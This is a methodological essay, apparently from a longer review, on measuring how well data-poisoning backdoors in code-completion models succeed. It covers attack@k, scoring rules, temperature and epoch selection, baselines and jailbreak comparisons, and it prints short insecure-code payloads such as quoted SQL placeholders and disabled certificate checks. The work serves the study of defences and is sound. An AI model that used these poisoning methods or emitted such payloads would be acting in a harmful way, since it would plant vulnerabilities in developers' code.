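Running code can reveal vulnerabilities that scanners overlook. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) examined 1,355 Python programs, many of them deliberately insecure. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in 654 of them. A small language model suspected vulnerabilities in 235 of these, and an AI agent then tried to exploit those programs in a sealed environment. It obtained at least partial evidence of a working exploit for 95 programs, or 14.5% of the 654. The weaknesses that the agent often confirmed and neither scanner flagged included hashing passwords with too few rounds, which Rubel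 and colleagues used.

For the other 140 suspected programs, the language model may have raised a false alarm, or the agent may have failed to exploit a real vulnerability. A failed exploit is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. The 14.5% also can't be applied to ordinary code, because the collection contained so much insecure code.

### Must it be the attacker's own insecure code?

Aghakhani and colleagues count a completion only if it contains the particular form of the weakness that the attack targets. Their SQL injection test shows how narrow this is. In each of these lines, a program deletes an e-mail address from a list of subscribers:

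```python
# Secure counterpart
cur.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))

# Payload: quotation marks around the placeholder
cur.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '%s'", (email,))

# Another SQL injection, which does not count
cur.execute(f"DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '{email}'")
```

In the first line, the database driver puts quotation marks around the address so that the database treats it as plain text. The extra quotation marks in the payload cancel this protection, so an attacker can enter an "address" that deletes the whole list. The third line has the same weakness because it pastes the address straight into the command.

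The strict rule is well justified because models also write the third line without any poisoning, so counting that line would credit the attack with mistakes it didn't cause. The poison teaches models to write the quoted placeholder, so the placeholder's appearance is much better evidence that the attack worked.

A developer who accepts the third line is no safer, however. Poisoning might also make a model more careless in general, and the strict rule would miss that effect entirely. It can even exaggerate the additional danger, as an invented example shows:

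| Per 100 completions | Quoted placeholder | Other SQL injection | Strict count | Count of all SQL injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| After poisoning | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The strict count rises by 20, but only ten more completions are vulnerable, because half of the payloads replaced other injections.

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, use a broader rule for a different kind of poisoning. Their attacker plants vulnerable code in a library used to supply a model with examples while it writes code. They count any output with the chosen weakness as a success, provided the planted example was among those the model received. By this rule, the attack succeeded in 80% to 93% of cases. The condition excludes cases in which the attack can't have played a part, but a model that received the example might have written the same weakness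 without it. The same check isn't possible for completion models, because nobody can look up which training files influenced a suggestion.

The strict count is better for comparing attacks, and the broad one for estimating the danger to users. Researchers can get both from the same completions if they record the payload and other forms of the weakness separately.

### When the model writes 2023 instead of 20

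One of Rubel and colleagues' experiments shows how a small change in a completion can make a successful attack count as a failure. The payload sets password hashing to 20 rounds, far below the minimum of 1,000 that the researchers take from the American standards agency NIST. In this version of the attack, the model has to copy the 20 from a copyright line with the year 2023, which CodeGen's tokenizer splits into `20` and `23`.

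The success rate was 68% on the smallest model, 2% on the middle one and 19% on the largest. The researchers read the completions and found that the larger models tended to write the whole year, 2023. That number is neither a copy of the attacker's code nor a weakness, because it differs from the payload and is above the threshold of 1,000.

The scoring rule matters a great deal here:

| Number of rounds | Exactly 20? | Text starts with "20"? | Below 1,000? |
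|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 500 | No hit | No hit | Hit |
| 2023 | No hit | Hit | No hit |
| 200000 | No hit | Hit | No hit |

A careless text search would make the attack look strong on the larger models and would count 200,000 rounds as the payload. A threshold of 10,000 would also count every occurrence of 2023 as a hit.

The attack taught the larger models to copy, despite their low success rates, but the text they copied was no longer insecure. Rubel and colleagues tested the copying separately by replacing the `20` in the copyright line with a random token and checking whether the same token appeared in the completion. The larger models did far better on this test than on the real payload. Nearly 94% of the random tokens were letters, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the models tend to keep numbers whole.

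A list of the numbers each model wrote would be more informative than the rate alone, because readers could apply a different threshold and see how many of the failures were years.

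## How do single completions become one success rate?

After marking each completion as a hit or a miss, researchers combine the results into one percentage. They do this in several ways, which can give very different rates. Suppose they sample ten completions for each of four prompts, and a poisoned model writes the payload in seven completions for the first prompt, three for the second, and none for the other two. Ten of the 40 completions are hits, so the success rate per completion is 25%. Two of the four prompts have at least one hit, so the success rate per prompt is 50%.

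The 25% is the per-completion rate and the 50% is attack@10. For N prompts with n completions each, where cᵢ is the number of hits for prompt i:

per-completion rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (N × n)

attack@k = (prompts with at least one hit in k completions) / N

Both depend on the chance pᵢ that a single completion of prompt i contains the payload. If the software draws each completion independently, all k of them miss with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected value of attack@k is therefore the average of

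1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

over all the prompts. For k = 1 this is just the average of pᵢ, so attack@1 and the per-completion rate estimate the same thing.

Some recent studies draw only one completion per prompt, so they don't have to choose between the two. *Hidden in the Comments* does this for 700 scenarios per model in each condition. Tran and colleagues also use one completion per prompt, but they always pick the most probable token instead of sampling. Their results don't depend on chance, but a payload always counts as a miss if its decisive token is a close second.

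### Ranks and confidence

Schuster and colleagues had no completions to count, because their models ranked a list of permitted options. If qᵢ is the rescaled probability of the payload for prompt i, their three measures are:

top-1 = (prompts where the payload ranks first) / N

top-5 = (prompts where the payload is among the first five) / N

confidence = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

Confidence corresponds to the per-completion success rate of an editor that samples from the list at temperature 1. Top-1 is the rate for an editor that always inserts the top-ranked completion, and top-5 is the rate for one that shows five suggestions.

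The three can disagree completely about the same attack. These are results for attacks on all files, before and after the researchers mixed the poison into the training data:

| Model and payload | Top-1 | Top-5 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-based, ECB encryption | 0.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2-based, SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 91.2% → 100.0% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-2-based, too few hashing rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | 96.6% → 99.9% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
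| Pythia, ECB encryption | 0.0% → 0.0% | 72.8% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Top-5 is useless in the first row because there are so few encryption modes that ECB was already among the first five before the attack. In the last row, top-5 is the only measure that changes, although the payload's probability still rounds to zero.

Top-1 and confidence can differ widely. In the hashing attack, the payload ranked first for 77.4% of the prompts, but its average probability was only 24.5% because the remaining probability was spread over many other numbers. An editor that inserts the top suggestion would show the payload about three times as often as one that samples.

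### What a larger k does

Allowing more attempts raises attack@k without any change in the model. If every prompt has the same chance of producing the payload, the formula gives:

| Chance per completion | attack@1 | attack@10 | attack@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 100% |

The measure comes from research on programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's Codex model and scored it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k makes sense for a programmer with good tests, who can run all the attempts and keep one that works. Chen and colleagues point out that an autocomplete tool has no such tests and should show the user a single completion.

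The per-completion rate is closer than attack@10 to what most developers experience, because developers rarely ask for ten suggestions at the same place. Attack@k is more useful for finding out whether a model can produce the payload at a given place at all.

A rate without its k is hard to interpret. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing an insecure suggestion back to the poison files that caused it. It defines the attack success rate as the proportion of target prompts for which the model generates the attacker's code. Removing the traced files reduced this rate to 3% or less. If 3% is attack@1, a developer who requests ten completions for each prompt could still see the payload at least once for up to 26% of prompts. If it is attack@10, the chance per completion could be as low as 0.3%.

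### Prompts are not alike

The calculation for 5% assumed equal prompts, and real prompts are very unequal. Yan and colleagues counted both completions and files for the `jinja2` payload, which makes it possible to check. SIMPLE's 154 hits in 400 completions, after one round of fine-tuning and with the added comment as the trigger, amount to 38.5%. If each prompt had that chance, the share of files with at least one hit in ten would be

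1 − (1 − 0.385)¹⁰ = 99%

The actual figure was 22 of 40, or 55%. The other attacks show the same pattern:

| Attack and trigger | Hits, of 400 completions | Files with a hit, of 40 | Files expected if prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE, comment | 154 | 22 | 40 |
| COVERT, comment | 25 | 9 | 19 |
| TrojanPuzzle, comment | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| SIMPLE, import line | 174 | 32 | 40 |
| CodeBreaker (medium disguise), import line | 175 | 22 | 40 |

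Yan and colleagues report the highest result from three temperatures and do not state whether both counts come from the same one. This doesn't affect the conclusion. Even if they chose the temperature separately for each count, no temperature produced hits in more than 22 files for SIMPLE with the comment, so the 154 hits came from at most 22 files. Those files averaged at least seven hits in ten, and the rest had none.

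The last two rows have practically the same per-completion rate, about 44%, but attack@10 is 80% for SIMPLE and 55% for CodeBreaker because CodeBreaker's hits were concentrated in fewer files. With the comment, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle are only one file apart, at 22.5% and 20%, but COVERT had nearly twice as many hits. By the third round of fine-tuning, COVERT's hits had risen from 25 to 32 while the number of files with a hit had fallen from 9 to 7, so its per-completion rate went up and its attack@10 went down.

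Unequal prompts also explain why attack@k often rises much more slowly than the formula for equal prompts predicts. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If every attempt at every problem had a 28.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues give three example problems with 90%, 17% and 0.5% chances of success per attempt. A hundred attempts are almost certain to solve the first two, but have a 61% chance of all failing on the third.

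When Aghakhani and colleagues increased the number of completions (k) from 10 to 50, SIMPLE's average success rate rose from 41.9% to 56.9% and TrojanPuzzle's from 20.4% to 38.5%. TrojanPuzzle's rate was about half of SIMPLE's at k = 10 and about two thirds at k = 50, apparently because more of TrojanPuzzle's prompts have a small chance of producing the payload. The gap between two attacks therefore depends on k, even when k is the same for both.

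The 99% calculated for SIMPLE is still a useful estimate of the risk for a developer who requests one completion at each of ten different places, if those places vary as much as the test prompts. If 38.5% of completions contain the payload on average, the chance of avoiding it at ten independent places is 0.615¹⁰, or less than 1%. One developer's files resemble each other, so the real risk is probably lower, between 55% and 99%. An attack that fails completely on 18 of 40 files can still reach nearly everyone who regularly writes this kind of code.

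### Using all the completions

To calculate attack@10, Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether any of the first ten of their 50 completions per prompt was a hit and ignored the other 40. Chen and colleagues use all of them. If c of n completions are hits, their estimate for the prompt is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k completions that contain no hit. With three hits in 50 and k = 10:

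1 − C(47, 10) / C(50, 10) = 1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 49.6%

Scoring this prompt on only its first ten completions gives either 0% or 100%, depending on where the three hits fall. The estimator instead averages that score over every possible order of the completions.

Both methods are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions they average out to the true value. This is obvious for the first ten completions, because they are simply ten independent draws. For the estimator, the proof weights the result for each possible number of hits i by its probability:

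expected value = 1 − Σᵢ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i), which gives

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ × Σᵢ C(n − k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The last sum is 1 because it adds up the probabilities of every possible number of hits in n − k completions.

The estimator varies less than the first-ten method. If 40 prompts each have a 5% chance of producing the payload per completion, the true attack@10 is 40.1%. Random sampling of completions gives the first-ten method a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the estimator with 50 completions per prompt. The gain is smaller when most prompts nearly always or nearly never produce the payload, and it disappears at k = 50, where both methods use all 50 completions. It is largest at k = 1, where the first-completion method uses only 40 results, while the estimator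 becomes c/n and uses all 2,000.

Chen and colleagues show that inserting the observed share of hits into the formula, as 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives a biased estimate. In the example with three hits in 50, it gives 46.1% instead of 49.6%. With only ten completions, one of them a hit, it gives 65% for attack@10, although the model produced the payload within ten attempts.

Neither method can reliably estimate success at a k much larger than the number of completions researchers drew. A prompt with no hit in ten completions may have no chance of producing the payload, or it may have a 5% chance per completion, in which case ten misses in a row happen 60% of the time. Ten completions can't distinguish these cases, but with 50, a prompt with a 5% chance would produce the payload at least once 92% of the time.

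### Reporting the best of three temperatures

Aghakhani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues each tested three temperatures and reported the highest success rate. This practice comes from research on programming ability, where Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts and only one has to work. Someone using a model to solve problems can choose the temperature that suits the number of attempts, but an attacker can't choose the temperature in the victim's editor.

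A small example shows how temperature affects the two measures. Suppose the model has to choose between the payload and the safe call, and each is a single token. At temperature 1, the payload has a 10% chance on prompt A and a 60% chance on prompt B. The softmax formula for temperature then gives:

| Temperature | Prompt A | Prompt B | Per-completion rate | attack@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 83% |
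| 0.2 | 0% | 88% | 44% | 50% |

The low temperature has the higher per-completion rate because it makes the payload, already the most likely completion on prompt B, even more likely. The high temperature has the higher attack@10 because it makes the payload more likely to appear on prompt A. A paper that reports the best result for each measure would report 44% per completion and 83% for attack@10, although no single temperature produces both.

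Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found much the same thing with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. They sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of the chat model Llama 2 under 49 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, and drew 49 responses to each request under each combination. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of single responses that complied stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one compliant response in 49 rose clearly with temperature.

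The difference came from how the chances of success were distributed across requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one. This hardly changes the average for single responses, but a request with even a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the higher rates come from combining varied responses with many attempts, and that the sampling settings alone do not make the model more vulnerable. Their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model fits this explanation less well, because its success rate for single responses also rose noticeably with temperature.

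Picking the highest of several results also introduces a bias, because the winner is partly the luckiest. The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the true attack@k is 50% at all three temperatures and the three results are independent. With 40 prompts, each result has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 7.9 percentage points

The highest of three independent, normally distributed results is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, which is 6.7 points here and would be 6.1 points for a true rate of 30%.

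The actual bias is smaller because the three results come from the same 40 prompts, and a prompt that is easy at one temperature is usually fairly easy at the others. If the results have a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 6.7 points to 3.0. The bias is also smaller when one temperature is truly better than the others, because chance then has less influence on which one scores highest.

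Researchers can avoid the bias by reporting the results for all three temperatures, which takes no extra computation. To get a single figure, they can choose the temperature on one set of prompts and measure the rate on another. With only 40 prompts, fixing the temperature in advance is more practical.

### Reporting the best round of fine-tuning

The same problem arises with epochs, the complete passes through the fine-tuning data. Aghakhani and colleagues tested their models after each of three epochs. Their printed averages and gaps imply the following attack@10 rates for the small CodeGen model across the four weaknesses:

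| Epoch | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1% | 43.1% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 44.4% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 36.3% | 16.9% |
| Average | 41.9% | 41.3% | 20.4% |

TrojanPuzzle reached 42% of SIMPLE's success rate after one epoch and 58% after two. Which model looks more vulnerable can also depend on the epoch. After one epoch, TrojanPuzzle's success rate was 26.9% on the model with 2.7 billion parameters and 18.1% on the one with 350 million. After three, the rates were 15.0% and 16.9%, respectively.

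Longer training weakened the attacks further. Aghakhani and colleagues continued training to ten epochs for path traversal, and attack@10 fell to 45% for SIMPLE, 50% for COVERT and 17.5% for TrojanPuzzle. They give the second-epoch rates as 72.5%, 77.5% and 52.5%, but their results for a defence imply 80%, 77.5% and 55%. The appendix plots the rates without printing the values, so it doesn't show which set is right. The two sets differ by three of 40 prompts for SIMPLE and one for TrojanPuzzle, and the decline is large either way, with TrojanPuzzle losing about two thirds of its success.

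The researchers had expected more training to fit the model more closely to the poison, as others had observed with image classifiers. Instead, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on more than half of the prompts at its best epoch but appeared weak after ten epochs, so its reported success rate depends on which epoch is tested.

The widely quoted best rates for path traversal, 80%, 80% and 55%, are each the highest of nine results, one for each combination of three temperatures and three epochs. In the worst case, where the nine results are independent and the true rate is 50%, the highest overstates the true rate by 11.7 points on average. The results are correlated, so the real bias is smaller. The main comparison averages over epochs, which avoids the part of the bias that comes from choosing an epoch.

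A fairer choice would be the epoch at which the victim would stop training. The victim knows nothing about the attack and would pick the model that works best on ordinary code. In these experiments, clean fine-tuning gave the lowest perplexity after the first epoch, while the researchers report the best HumanEval scores after the third. A victim using either measure would not choose the second epoch, which has the highest average rate for every attack.

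### Which rates can be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that before comparing two success rates, researchers should ask what each one estimates and whether the comparison would be meaningful if both numbers were known exactly. They call this requirement *conceptual coherence*. In a drug trial, comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail it, however many patients took part, because the two numbers measure different things.

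Their main example is a jailbreak study by Huang and co-workers, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival. For each request, the new method drew eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while the rival drew one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

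Repeated attempts can make even an unmodified request look like an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response complied. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported 88% for the best one on this model, although it judged success differently. A poisoning test therefore needs to give the unpoisoned model as many attempts as the poisoned one.

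Names don't reliably identify the measure. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" to mean that at least one of many attempts succeeded, which is attack@k. Schuster and colleagues use it to mean that the payload was the model's first choice, a much stricter condition. In the jailbreak literature, the term can also mean the success rate of the single best prompt template.

Published rates for poisoned code models often can't be converted from one measure to the other, but they do set limits:

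per-completion rate ≤ attack@k ≤ 1 − (1 − per-completion rate)ᵏ

Attack@k equals the lower limit if each prompt always or never produces the payload, and the upper limit if all prompts are equally likely to produce it. For path traversal, Rubel and colleagues found the payload in 64% of completions on their smallest model, which would give an attack@10 between 64% and practically 100%. SIMPLE's best attack@10 for the same weakness was 80%, which corresponds to a per-completion rate between 15% and 80%. Because 64% falls within that range, we couldn't tell from these figures which attack produces the payload more often, even if the cut point, trigger and poison had been the same.

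Publishing the number of hits for each prompt would solve most of this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse. For a test with 40 prompts, three temperatures and three epochs, the complete record is 360 counts per attack. Readers could use these counts to calculate the per-completion rate and attack@k at any tested temperature and epoch, for any k up to the number of completions drawn per prompt.

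## How much of the rate is due to the attack, and how much to baseline and chance?

In Rubel and colleagues' encryption test, their largest model wrote the ECB payload at least once in ten attempts for 41% of the triggered prompts and for 45% of the same files without the trigger. The trigger had no visible effect, but a reader who saw only the 41% might think the attack was moderately successful.

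Two comparisons help interpret an attack success rate. Comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one on the same prompts shows how much the attacker's files changed the model. Comparing triggered with clean prompts on the poisoned model shows whether the payload depends on the trigger. A poisoned model that writes the payload on triggered and clean prompts alike differs greatly from an unpoisoned model, even though the trigger has no effect.

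The trigger can also affect the rate without any poisoning. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests of TrojanPuzzle, the payload turns off a certificate check with the argument `verify=False`, and the trigger is a comment that mentions the verification setting and the word "False". Even an unpoisoned model might produce `verify=False` when its prompt contains that comment. To rule this out, researchers have to test the unpoisoned model on the triggered prompts as well.

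Rubel and colleagues did this for their version of TrojanPuzzle, in which the small model copies part of the payload from a licence or copyright line. These are the shares of completions with the payload when 2% of the training data was poisoned:

| Weakness | Unpoisoned model, triggered prompts | Poisoned model, clean prompts | Poisoned model, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 3% | 5% | 66% |
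| Password hashing | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| SQL injection | 3% | 4% | 6% |

For path traversal and password hashing, nearly all the successes require both the poison and the trigger. For SQL injection, about half of the 6% would probably have occurred anyway. The SQL injection rate was also higher, at 11%, when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned, which is hard to explain if the model was learning the attack.

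### Why the control needs fine-tuning too

Aghakhani and colleagues measured base rates on their small CodeGen model before any fine-tuning:

| Weakness | attack@1 | attack@10 | attack@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 2.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| SQL injection | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 12.5% baseline is five prompts, since each weakness has 40. SIMPLE's best attack@10 for path traversal was 80%, so the attack appears to have added about 67 percentage points.

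The poisoned model was fine-tuned on about 80,000 ordinary Python files as well as the poison, and those files can change the base rate by themselves. Yan and colleagues drew their clean files from a pool in which 471 files already turned off the certificate check. At their sampling rate, about 87 of these would end up in the fine-tuning data, more than half as many as the 140 poison files with the payload. The same draw would include about 670 files that call the function safely, so clean fine-tuning could push the base rate either way.

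The proper control is a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data alone. Rubel and colleagues trained their control with the same settings as the poisoned model, also for a single pass through the data. The control was trained on slightly fewer files, because they made the poisoned set by adding files to the clean one.

The first version of the TrojanPuzzle paper also included this control, and reported that unpoisoned models never wrote a payload for any prompt, before or after clean fine-tuning. The revised version, with the same number of attempts and prompts, reports a rate of 12.5% (5 of 40 prompts) for path traversal before fine-tuning. Different test files or a different scoring rule could explain the change. If the two versions differed only in their random choice of files, a split as uneven as zero to five would occur about once in 18 tries.

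A base rate also gives defences a realistic target. Rubel and colleagues tried *fine-pruning*, which switches off neurons that clean code rarely activates and then trains the model further on clean files. On the path-traversal prompts, the directional-map attack's attack@10 fell from 86% to 23%. The rate was also 23% without the trigger, so the defence had probably removed the attack and left only the model's ordinary behaviour. Without that comparison, the 23% could be mistaken for a partly surviving attack.

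### When clean prompts produce the payload too

Yan and colleagues' results on clean prompts show how misleading a success rate can be without a comparison. Each cell below gives the number of files, out of 40, for which a model wrote the payload at least once in ten attempts after one round of fine-tuning. Triggered prompts are before the slash and clean prompts after it. In the last row, the code has to set the network address a server listens on, and the payload, `0.0.0.0`, makes the server listen on all of its addresses, including public ones.

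| Test and trigger | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle | CodeBreaker, lightest disguise | CodeBreaker, medium disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, comment | 22 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 3 | 25 / 1 | 23 / 1 |
| Cross-site scripting, `import freq` | 21 / 14 | 10 / 11 | Not tested | 22 / 13 | 20 / 16 |
| Certificate check, comment | 33 / 16 | 35 / 12 | 35 / 13 | 31 / 1 | 23 / 0 |
| Server address, comment | 29 / 32 | 28 / 31 | 4 / 5 | 32 / 22 | 28 / 6 |

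With the `import freq` trigger, COVERT has a success rate of 25% on triggered prompts and 27.5% on clean ones. By this measure, the trigger has no effect.

The poison almost certainly had an effect. The `jinja2` payload is very rare in ordinary code, and COVERT's other model, which Yan and colleagues trained with the comment as its trigger, wrote it for none of the 40 clean prompts. The base rate must therefore be close to zero. The attack made the model less secure for everyone who writes this kind of code, although it was supposed to affect only files with the trigger. This is worse for the public, and also bad for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because more people will see the payload.

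Counting completions instead of files gives a slightly different result. COVERT produced 72 hits in 400 completions on triggered prompts and 41 on clean ones, so the trigger may have made the payload more frequent in the files where the payload appeared. (The best temperature may differ between the two counts.) The gap widened with training. After three rounds, the model wrote the payload for 17 triggered files (118 hits) and seven clean ones (13 hits). It apparently needed the extra rounds to learn to leave the payload out when the trigger was absent.

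The certificate test has many clean hits for a different reason. SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle all use the plain `verify=False`, and their models wrote it for 12 to 16 of the clean files. CodeBreaker uses two disguised equivalents that programmers hardly ever write, and one appeared in a single clean file and the other in none. If the poisoning were affecting clean prompts, the disguised payloads should have appeared there more often too. The clean hits for the plain payload are therefore probably mostly base rate, and the attack may not be responsible for a good part of SIMPLE's 33 files.

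In the server test, SIMPLE's model wrote the payload for more clean files than triggered ones. A high base rate is a less likely explanation here, because TrojanPuzzle's model, which should have the same base rate, wrote the payload for only five clean files. The comparison is imperfect because TrojanPuzzle's poison often led its model to write the address without quotation marks, which is invalid Python and doesn't count as a hit. This could have displaced the quoted form and lowered the count.

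Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on clean data but used it only to compare perplexity and HumanEval scores. Running that model on the clean and triggered prompts for one weakness would take 2,400 completions and would directly separate the base rate from spillover.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a general argument that applies to these cases. Red-team evaluations are tests that try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a test makes 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones misbehave. If a model passes, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the test instead makes 90% of both kinds misbehave, passing it doesn't change those odds. The value of a 90% success rate on dangerous models as evidence therefore depends on the rate for safe ones.

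The same reasoning applies to triggers. With SIMPLE and the comment, the payload appeared for 22 triggered files and three clean ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds that the trigger is present by about seven. With COVERT and `import freq`, the ratio is 10 to 11, so seeing the payload gives practically no evidence about whether the trigger is present.

### What can replace the clean prompt?

When the trigger is part of the code's context, as in the revised TrojanPuzzle tests, the prompt has no natural version without it, because removing the trigger also removes the choice being tested. The best alternative is to give the same prompts to a model fine-tuned on clean data. Comparing the two models shows the effect of the poison, but not how far that effect spreads beyond the targeted situation.

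Prompts from neighbouring situations can test whether the attack has spread. For example, a script that fills in an e-mail template can reasonably use `jinja2` directly, and no web visitor is involved. The payload will sometimes appear in such scripts without any attack, so researchers again need the clean model's rate for comparison. If the poisoned model writes the payload much more often than the clean model, the attack has spread.

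A third option is a placebo model. In the revised attacks, SIMPLE's poison consists of 16 copies of each of ten base files. Researchers could fine-tune another model on the same copies with the safe calls left in place. Comparing it with the poisoned model would separate the payload's effect from the effect of training repeatedly on the same ten files. But the repeated safe calls could lower the placebo model's base rate, so it should only supplement the ordinary control.

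### What 40 prompts can show

Even with a perfect control, the rate depends on which files happened to be in the test. A *confidence interval* gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If you repeated the test 100 times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If p is the observed share of n prompts and z = 1.96, its limits are

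[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the sample sizes that Aghakhani and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues used, this gives:

| Observed attack@k | Interval with 40 prompts | Interval with 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 9% | 0% to 3% |
| 12.5% | 5% to 26% | 8% to 20% |
| 25% | 14% to 40% | 18% to 33% |
| 50% | 35% to 65% | 41% to 59% |
| 80% | 65% to 90% | 72% to 86% |

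Twenty hits in 40 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one third to two thirds. Such intervals assume that the test files are a random sample of the code that matters. The files come from finished public projects, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also describe only the model tested, and another training run with different base files could produce a somewhat different model.

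Chance matters when researchers conclude that a change made no difference. Aghakhani and colleagues tripled the amount of clean data in the path-traversal test but kept the same poison, which cut the poisoned share from 0.2% to 0.067%. The best attack@10 for SIMPLE fell from 80% to 77.5%, while COVERT stayed at 80% and TrojanPuzzle at 55%. The attacks clearly survived the dilution. But the test had only 40 prompts, so SIMPLE's drop amounts to a single prompt, and the test could easily have missed a real decline of ten percentage points.

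### Why more completions do not replace prompts

Drawing 50 completions from each of 40 prompts gives 2,000 results, but they are not independent evidence. If the model writes the payload in the first nine completions of a prompt, it will probably write it in the tenth too.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, the *design effect*. For N prompts with m completions each, the effective number of independent completions is roughly

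N × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between completions of the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompts are all alike and 1 if each prompt always or never produces the payload.

SIMPLE's 154 hits in 400 completions, with the comment as the trigger, came from at most 22 of the 40 files. Even if those files shared the hits equally, ρ would be about 0.46. With that value, the formula gives:

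| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Total completions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 78 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 85 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 87 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 156 |

SIMPLE's per-completion rate of 38.5% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points if all 400 completions were independent. Because completions of the same prompt are not independent, going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt adds 1,600 completions but only about as much information as seven independent ones, whereas doubling the number of prompts adds 400 completions and doubles the information.

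Kaur gives an example of how sampling several completions per prompt can cause confusion. The model card for Claude 2, a chat model Anthropic released in 2023, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number that were harmful. So the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, is unknown. Kaur recommends that evaluators report the number of completions per prompt and how correlated those completions are.

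### Testing the same file twice

Paired prompts make better use of a small sample because each file serves as its own control. Rubel and colleagues analyse their pairs with *McNemar's test*, which uses only the prompts whose result changes when the trigger is added. If the trigger has no effect, a change is equally likely in either direction.

Suppose n prompts change, and s of them change in the less common direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven, if the trigger has no effect, is

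p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] / 2ⁿ

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 is "significant".

The test requires a yes or no for each prompt, but the researchers have ten completions per prompt, so they convert these to a single result in two ways. In the "1-and-1" version, a clean or triggered prompt counts as a hit if at least one of its ten completions contains the payload, so this version tests attack@10. The "2-and-7" version is much stricter because a clean prompt counts as a hit with at least two payloads, while a triggered prompt needs at least seven. It tests whether the model writes the payload reliably with the trigger and almost never without it.

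An invented example with ten prompts shows how far apart the two versions can be:

| Prompt | Payloads in 10 clean completions | Payloads in 10 triggered completions | 1-and-1: hits | 2-and-7: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | Triggered only | Triggered only |
| B | 0 | 5 | Triggered only | Neither |
| C | 0 | 4 | Triggered only | Neither |
| D | 0 | 3 | Triggered only | Neither |
| E | 0 | 2 | Triggered only | Neither |
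| F | 0 | 1 | Triggered only | Neither |
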